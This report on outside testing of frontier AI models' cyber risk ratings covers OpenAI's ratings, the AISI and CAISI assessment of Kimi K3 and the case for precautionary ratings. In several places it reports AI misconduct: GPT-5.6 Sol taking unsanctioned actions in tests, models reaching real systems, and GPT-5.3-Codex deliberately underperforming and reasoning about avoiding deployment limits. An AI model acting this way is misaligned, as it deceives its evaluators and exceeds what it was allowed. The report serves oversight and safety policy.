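Outside tests that confirm a Critical rating don't check for the more worrying error, which is rating a model too low. A developer's commercial interest mostly pushes it towards that error, because although an alarming rating can be good advertising, it also brings restrictions that cost money. Outside tests therefore matter most for models that a developer has placed just below a threshold. In September, OpenAI treated two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High rather than Critical. An independent attempt to show that either one is Critical would be a harder test of OpenAI's judgement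 than confirming a Critical rating. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that outsiders focus on repeating results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold.

Few organisations can do this work, and they have no common technical standards. To repeat a test exactly, they need the original prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model, some of which the developer may want to keep secret. Testers who depend on a developer for access also have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Irregular, for instance, thanked OpenAI in its Astra report but also published the failures on hardened targets, which fit poorly with OpenAI's rating.

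Preparing for outside review can reveal incidents that a developer's own search missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real systems, but the search left out a set of transcripts. Staff found the set in August while preparing files for METR, and it contained a fourth incident.

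But having more testers also creates more places where an agent can escape control. OpenAI says it did not learn until August 3 that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unsanctioned actions in AISI's July tests.

### Kimi K3 and models that nobody can recall

Governments can also assess a model whose developer has not asked for a rating. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available online on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment on July 23, just before anyone could download the weights.

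Their main finding was that Kimi K3 performed well below the strongest American models but above GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at cyber tasks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench flaws used to run the model's own code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

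NIST also places the models on a single scale of cyber ability, on which a gap of 400 points means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. For a gap of *d* points:

odds for the stronger model = odds for the weaker model × 10^(d ÷ 400)

If the stronger model solves half of a set of tasks, its odds of solving one are 1 to 1. A model 400 points below it has odds of 1 to 10, so it solves about 9%. Kimi K3's place on this scale is uncertain because its score comes from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores come from more tests.

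The institutes also judged Kimi K3 in absolute terms. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access, because it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. One success is enough to show that the model can do this, but the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

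AISI and CAISI did not say whether Kimi K3 had crossed a danger threshold or whether Moonshot should publish it. The description "well below the frontier" is a poor guide to whether publishing the weights is safe, because the closed models in the comparison have safeguards in public use, which the institutes switched off for their tests. An attacker choosing among models without such safeguards would compare Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3 was a clear advance over that model.

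A developer can withdraw a closed model or tighten its safeguards after a mistake, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Suppose that a developer would need two months to notice that a closed model was dangerous and withdraw it, whereas an open model would keep causing harm at the same rate for two years. The mistake would then cost 12 times as much. In the earlier example, the cost of wrongly releasing a model would rise from $100 million to $1.2 billion. If restricting a harmless model still cost $10 million, the developer should hold back an open model whenever:

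p > 10 ÷ (10 + 1,200) ≈ 0.8%

In this example, which uses invented figures, the cutoff for the closed model was 9%. The harm from an open model might fade sooner as defenders fix flaws. Restricting the open model could also cost more, because small organisations without access to the best closed models would lose a useful defensive tool. If that cost were $30 million, the open model's cutoff would be about 2.4%, still far below the closed model's.

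Testing tends to happen too late for such a strict standard. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited the institutes to a selection of tests, and AISI planned to run its usual set once the weights were public. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights. AISI could still use results from the fuller tests to warn defenders, but they would come too late to inform the decision to release.

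Open models also limit what restricting a closed model can achieve. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports AISI's finding that the gap in cyber ability between open and closed models had shrunk during the year. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, restricting a closed model gives defenders roughly that long to prepare.

### The argument over precaution

The best argument for acting when a developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability is that a model's failure on a test is weak evidence of safety, especially if the model may be hiding what it can do. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on purpose on knowledge questions and in some cases reasoned about avoiding limits on its deployment. A company that waited for definitive proof of danger could release several dangerous models before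 it had that proof.

Acting as a precaution also gives a company practice with safeguards. OpenAI introduced its High safeguards in February and strengthened them with each later release. If it had waited for proof, it might have tested its first serious cyber safeguards on Astra.

The restrictions mostly burden defenders. For GPT-5.3-Codex they were fairly light. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company redirected suspicious requests to a weaker model and expected this to affect very little traffic. OpenAI's own tests of defensive work show that the restrictions on Astra are much heavier. Daybreak Blue is OpenAI's programme for approved defenders.

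| Task | Astra, standard access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Authorised red teaming | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

Defenders often need a working exploit to decide which flaws to fix first. The safeguards barely hinder an approved security company, but a volunteer who maintains a free program, or a small water company with no security staff, may never apply for access. OpenAI acknowledged before the release that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. These difficulties are a reason to make access easier for defenders, but a weaker reason to rate the model lower, because anyone with unrestricted access could use the same exploits to attack.

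Precaution can also make a rating less informative. OpenAI's High level covers both GPT-5.3-Codex, which solved no CyScenarioBench attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which succeeded in 27% of its attempts. A customer or government that knows only the rating cannot tell these models apart. Poor tests make this worse, because a company that knows less about a model has more trouble ruling anything out. If models keep receiving the rating without causing serious harm, people may stop taking it seriously.

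A company can avoid much of this by stating how confident it is when it publishes a rating, as OpenAI did for both GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra. It should also treat a precautionary rating as temporary and say what evidence would confirm or remove it. OpenAI replaced its provisional judgement on Astra with a positive finding in less than four weeks, and the safeguards were already going into place in the meantime.
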